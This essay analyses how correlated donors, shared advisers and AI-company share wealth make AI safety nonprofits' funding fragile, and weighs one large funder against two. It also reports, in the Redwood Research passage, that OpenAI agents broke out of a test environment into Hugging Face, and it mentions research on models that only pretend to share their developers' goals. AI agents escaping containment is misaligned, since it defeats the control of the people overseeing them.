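A nonprofit's income from four independent donors is half as volatile as the same total from one donor. If the correlation between the donors' giving is 0.8, the four are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent donors, and volatility falls by just 8%.

| Actual donors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
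| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of donors can never exceed 1/r, however many the nonprofit finds, so even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If MIRI's 350 donors had all given the same amount and r had been 0.1, they would have counted as about 10 independent donors.

When donors give different amounts, the formula becomes 1/(H + r(1 − H)), where H is the sum of their squared shares. For the larger AI safety funders in 2026, H is about 0.33, so they are equivalent to about three equal, independent funders if r is 0, and about 1.5 if r is 0.5.

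Nobody can measure r precisely, because most nonprofits have only a few years of records and donors change their plans. The formula also describes ordinary changes in income better than disasters. Suppose four donors each have a 10% chance of stopping next year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all four stop is 1 in 10,000. If half of each donor's risk comes from a market crash that would stop all of them, the chance is about 1 in 20, though they still count as 1.7 donors under the formula.

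### Donors who lose money together

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had pledged to give away his cryptocurrency fortune through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He lost it all when FTX collapsed in 2022, according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. Shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, fell by almost two-thirds that year. A nonprofit funded by both men had money from two industries, but both fortunes shrank in the same year.

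FTX's collapse was still reducing another donor's gifts to Lightcone Infrastructure years later. That donor, Jaan Tallinn, and an associated organization put $1.7M towards Lightcone's settlement with FTX's estate, so he pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone.

Cryptocurrency prices can affect small donors too. MIRI notes that cryptocurrency markets were down for much of the last quarter of 2025 and suggests this may have reduced gifts to its fundraiser. Cryptocurrency holders had given it substantial support in earlier boom years. They would have appeared in its records as many separate donors, but a fall in one market could affect them all. Moskovitz's $10M soon more than covered any loss.

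### Donors who reach the same decision

Checking a nonprofit's work takes time, so donors often rely on the same advisers. Coefficient Giving advised more than 20 individuals who were giving significant amounts to AI safety in 2025. Across all causes, it directed over $200M that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to a conversation with Tuna published by Stanford PACS (2026). If three donors support a nonprofit on Coefficient's advice and Coefficient changes its mind, the nonprofit could lose all three.

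Coefficient admits that it has blind spots. It was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that work. A funder that copied Coefficient would have been just as slow.

Independent donors could fill more of these gaps, but few have time to look for them. jefftk (2024), in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, lists several things individuals can support more easily than Open Philanthropy could, such as projects that might embarrass a large foundation and policy groups that critics could attack for taking billionaires' money. Even so, jefftk's family has mostly given to pooled funds, because comparing projects takes a lot of work and both adults have full-time jobs. He would like a cheap advisory service for people who give about $20,000–100,000 a year. The service would probably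 improve their choices, but they would all be relying on the same adviser.

Donors can also cut their support for political reasons, even if they still value a nonprofit's work. Lightcone Infrastructure says many of its institutional funders stopped or greatly reduced their support because of "political or institutional constraints on their giving" rather than doubts about its cost-effectiveness.

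This account comes from Lightcone's own fundraising appeal, but Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, partly supports it. Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, because Good Ventures chose to leave this area of work. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but he wasn't sure what the decision would have been. He also suspected that extra money becomes less useful more quickly at Lightcone than at many other grantees.

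SFF still funds Lightcone, but about half of SFF's recommenders have typically been barred from recommending money for Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. If the full panel would have recommended $1M, but these recusals cut that to $500,000 and Tallinn then paid half, Lightcone would receive $250,000. Being well known in a small community has helped Lightcone find individual donors, but it also prevents some of the people most likely to support it from recommending SFF grants to it.

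### The same money under several names

Large donors also give through the platforms and grant rounds that nonprofits use to diversify. Suppose a nonprofit gets $1M from Coefficient, $600,000 from SFF and $400,000 from Lightcone Commons. It appears to have three funders, the largest of which provides half its income.

Moskovitz is paying for $29M of the $64M that Manifund expects SFF to give in 2026, or 45%. His $5M was about 21% of the early pledges to Lightcone Commons. If each nonprofit's grant contains the same mix of donors as the whole round, and Coefficient's grant comes entirely from Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple provide

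$1M + 0.45 × $600,000 + 0.21 × $400,000 = $1.35M

or 68% of the nonprofit's income. If they stopped giving, the other donors might pay for some of the lost grants. But a director who wants to know how much would remain has to ask each funder where its money comes from.

The grant rounds still add partly independent judgement, even when they distribute the same person's money, because SFF's recommenders and Lightcone Commons' evaluators can support a project that Coefficient rejected.

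### Money from AI company shares

AI company shares could soon make the field much richer, but could also make its donors more alike. In May 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) described the money that might become available from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's seven co-founders and Anthropic's employees. The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $220B, and the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

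Ransohoff put the three pools at roughly $370B, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Spending 10% of that each year would mean $37B in new annual giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this to "$40-ish billion" in his interview with Smith and said it was less than 10% of total US philanthropy. If 5% of the $37B went to AI safety, that would match the $1.85B that Manifund expects from all the larger funders in 2026.

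The estimate assumes that the companies keep their value, that donors can sell their shares and that they give quickly. Ransohoff notes that the total could approach $100B a year if valuations doubled and donors spent faster, but would be about $9B if valuations halved and donors spent 5% a year. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

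Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). The following are the main sums that people connected to Anthropic have promised, or that the company has set aside.

| Money | Estimated value | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112B | They may have to wait up to a year to sell |
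| Employees' pledges | about $23B | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring |
| Anthropic's match for employees' gifts | about $53B | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $80B | Meant to increase AI's benefits, so safety groups may get little |

The first figure comes from KSL and the other three from UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which repeats TechCrunch's estimates. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to groups linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research.

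Most of this money has been promised but not yet given. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. More can sell from December 15. Some employees may put shares in donor-advised funds and take years to choose the nonprofits. OpenAI's current and former staff got a chance to donate shares in November 2025, after an 18-month delay, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

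The value of Anthropic shares also changes fast. Before the listing, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledges at $37.8B, about a third of what the pledges were worth at the listing price. By late November the shares had fallen to $82.79, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. On December 3 they traded at $121.04, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. That difference changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund's roughly 850 million shares by more than $32B, almost as much as Ransohoff's estimate of yearly giving.

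Donors can protect nonprofits from these swings by selling their shares early and investing the proceeds more broadly. If a donor promises $1M a year for three years but keeps the money in Anthropic shares, the nonprofit bears the risk that the share price falls. Selling $3M of shares at the start would let the donor keep the promise even if the price halved.

### If the overseen pay their overseers

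Some AI safety nonprofits investigate the companies creating this new wealth. The Next Web warns that if AI shares fell, money for scrutinizing AI would shrink just as the need for scrutiny grew.

Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. If AI models had stopped improving, there might be less to worry about. If the cause was a serious accident, evaluators would have more to investigate and less money to do it with. Companies short of money could also be tempted to spend less on safety. Anthropic has committed to about $895B of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so it would be under great pressure if its income fell short.

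Rising share prices create a different problem by giving an AI company's employees more money to donate. Suppose 1,000 of them each give to the safety groups they find most convincing. Many probably believe their employer should keep building AI, so groups that help it do so more safely would tend to raise more than groups that want to stop it. This can happen without anyone giving an instruction or threatening to withdraw a grant. After a few years, the groups that could argue for strict limits on the company might be too small to have much influence.

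Employees' views vary, and some have funded more scrutiny of their own employers, as AVERI's donors did. METR avoids the conflict by refusing employees' gifts, but a group with fewer other donors might have to close if it did the same. A simple check would be to compare funding growth for groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies with growth for groups that don't.

Berger defends philanthropy's role in overseeing AI. He told Smith that governments don't move as fast and that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. He also said that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that nonprofits can train people regulators may later hire.

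Berger's main example is Redwood Research. In November 2025 it received a $36.6M grant from Coefficient for work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Berger says Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

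The case supports his claim that donors can build expertise before governments need it. It is weaker evidence about the new money, because most of Coefficient's funding has come from a Facebook fortune and the company under investigation was OpenAI, not Anthropic. Smith says Anthropic's executives favor Coefficient, but Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A harder test would be a Redwood investigation of a serious failure at Anthropic after its employees had become major donors to Coefficient.

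### Two large funders or one twice as big?

If new donors have another $1B a year to give, they could double Coefficient's budget or create a second funder of the same size. The main argument for a second funder is that a nonprofit rejected by one could apply to the other. At present, one grantmaker's decision can determine whether a group survives, because few other funders could replace a grant from Coefficient.

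Suppose a large funder and a second funder each wrongly reject 30% of good projects. If they decide independently, only 9% of good projects are rejected by both. The second funder helps much less if the two think alike. With a correlation of 0.8 between their mistakes, 26% of good projects are still rejected by both.

A second funder would limit the damage from a scandal or a change of strategy at the first. It could specialize in a different size of grant, since a process designed for $100M grants is likely to be slow and expensive for $100,000 ones. A single funder may also be unable to hire fast enough to spend all the new money, which could then sit unused for years.

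Critics reply that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder would probably hire them from the old one. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease. Such hires might repeat the old funder's mistakes, but newcomers would probably make worse grants at first. Two funders would also pay twice for some of the same research and might both fund a project that needed only one grant.

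A more serious objection is that harmful projects are more likely to be funded when several funders can act alone. A project that accidentally helps companies build dangerous AI sooner, for example, needs approval from only the most enthusiastic funder. If each funder approves 5% of harmful projects, two independent funders approve almost 10% between them, and ten approve 40%.

The two kinds of mistake can be weighed against each other. Suppose 40 good projects and 5 harmful ones apply.

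| | One funder | Two independent funders |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that get nothing | 12 | 3.6 |
| Harmful projects that get money | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The second funder saves about 8 good projects and adds about a quarter of a harmful one. With these made-up error rates, the second funder is worth having unless one harmful project does more damage than 35 good ones can offset. Someone who thinks a single bad AI project could be catastrophic might reasonably prefer one careful funder, although that funder could also make a catastrophic mistake, and no comparable funder would be there to challenge it.

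Funders can reduce the danger by consulting each other before they approve risky projects. But if they also discuss every ordinary application, their decisions become more alike and applicants lose much of the benefit of a second opinion. Funders would preserve more of that benefit if they shared warnings about harm but kept their other evaluations separate.

Coefficient also wants more large funders. In July 2026, Berger said there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches", according to KSL. The most likely candidates are the OpenAI Foundation and any foundations that Anthropic's co-founders create. Those funders could judge projects differently from Coefficient, but their wealth would depend on AI shares. Coefficient also has ties to AI wealth through Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't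 profit from it personally.

### Which sources are least correlated?

Adding one unrelated donor can stabilize a nonprofit's income more than adding any number of similar ones. A nonprofit that has one donor with AI wealth will have 1.8 effective donors if it adds another of equal size with r = 0.1, but no more than 1.25 if it adds only donors with r = 0.8, however many it adds.

Income from signed government contracts is probably the least correlated with AI wealth, at least until the contracts end. Customers outside the AI industry and donors who made their money in other fields also help diversify income. So do large general foundations such as Pew and Packard, which have their own staff and priorities and are less likely to follow one AI safety adviser's opinion.

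None of these sources is completely independent of AI share prices. The Nasdaq, where many large technology companies are listed, fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that, by the end of the year, index-tracking funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. A foundation with no interest in AI may therefore own some Anthropic shares through an index fund. It would still lose much less in an AI crash than a donor whose whole fortune was in one AI company.

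Few AI safety groups have these sources because donors who already care about the subject are easier to reach. A reference that would persuade a funder in the field may mean nothing to a general foundation. Lightcone has another problem, because the government and AI company programs it has looked at pay for research but not for the forums and venues researchers use.
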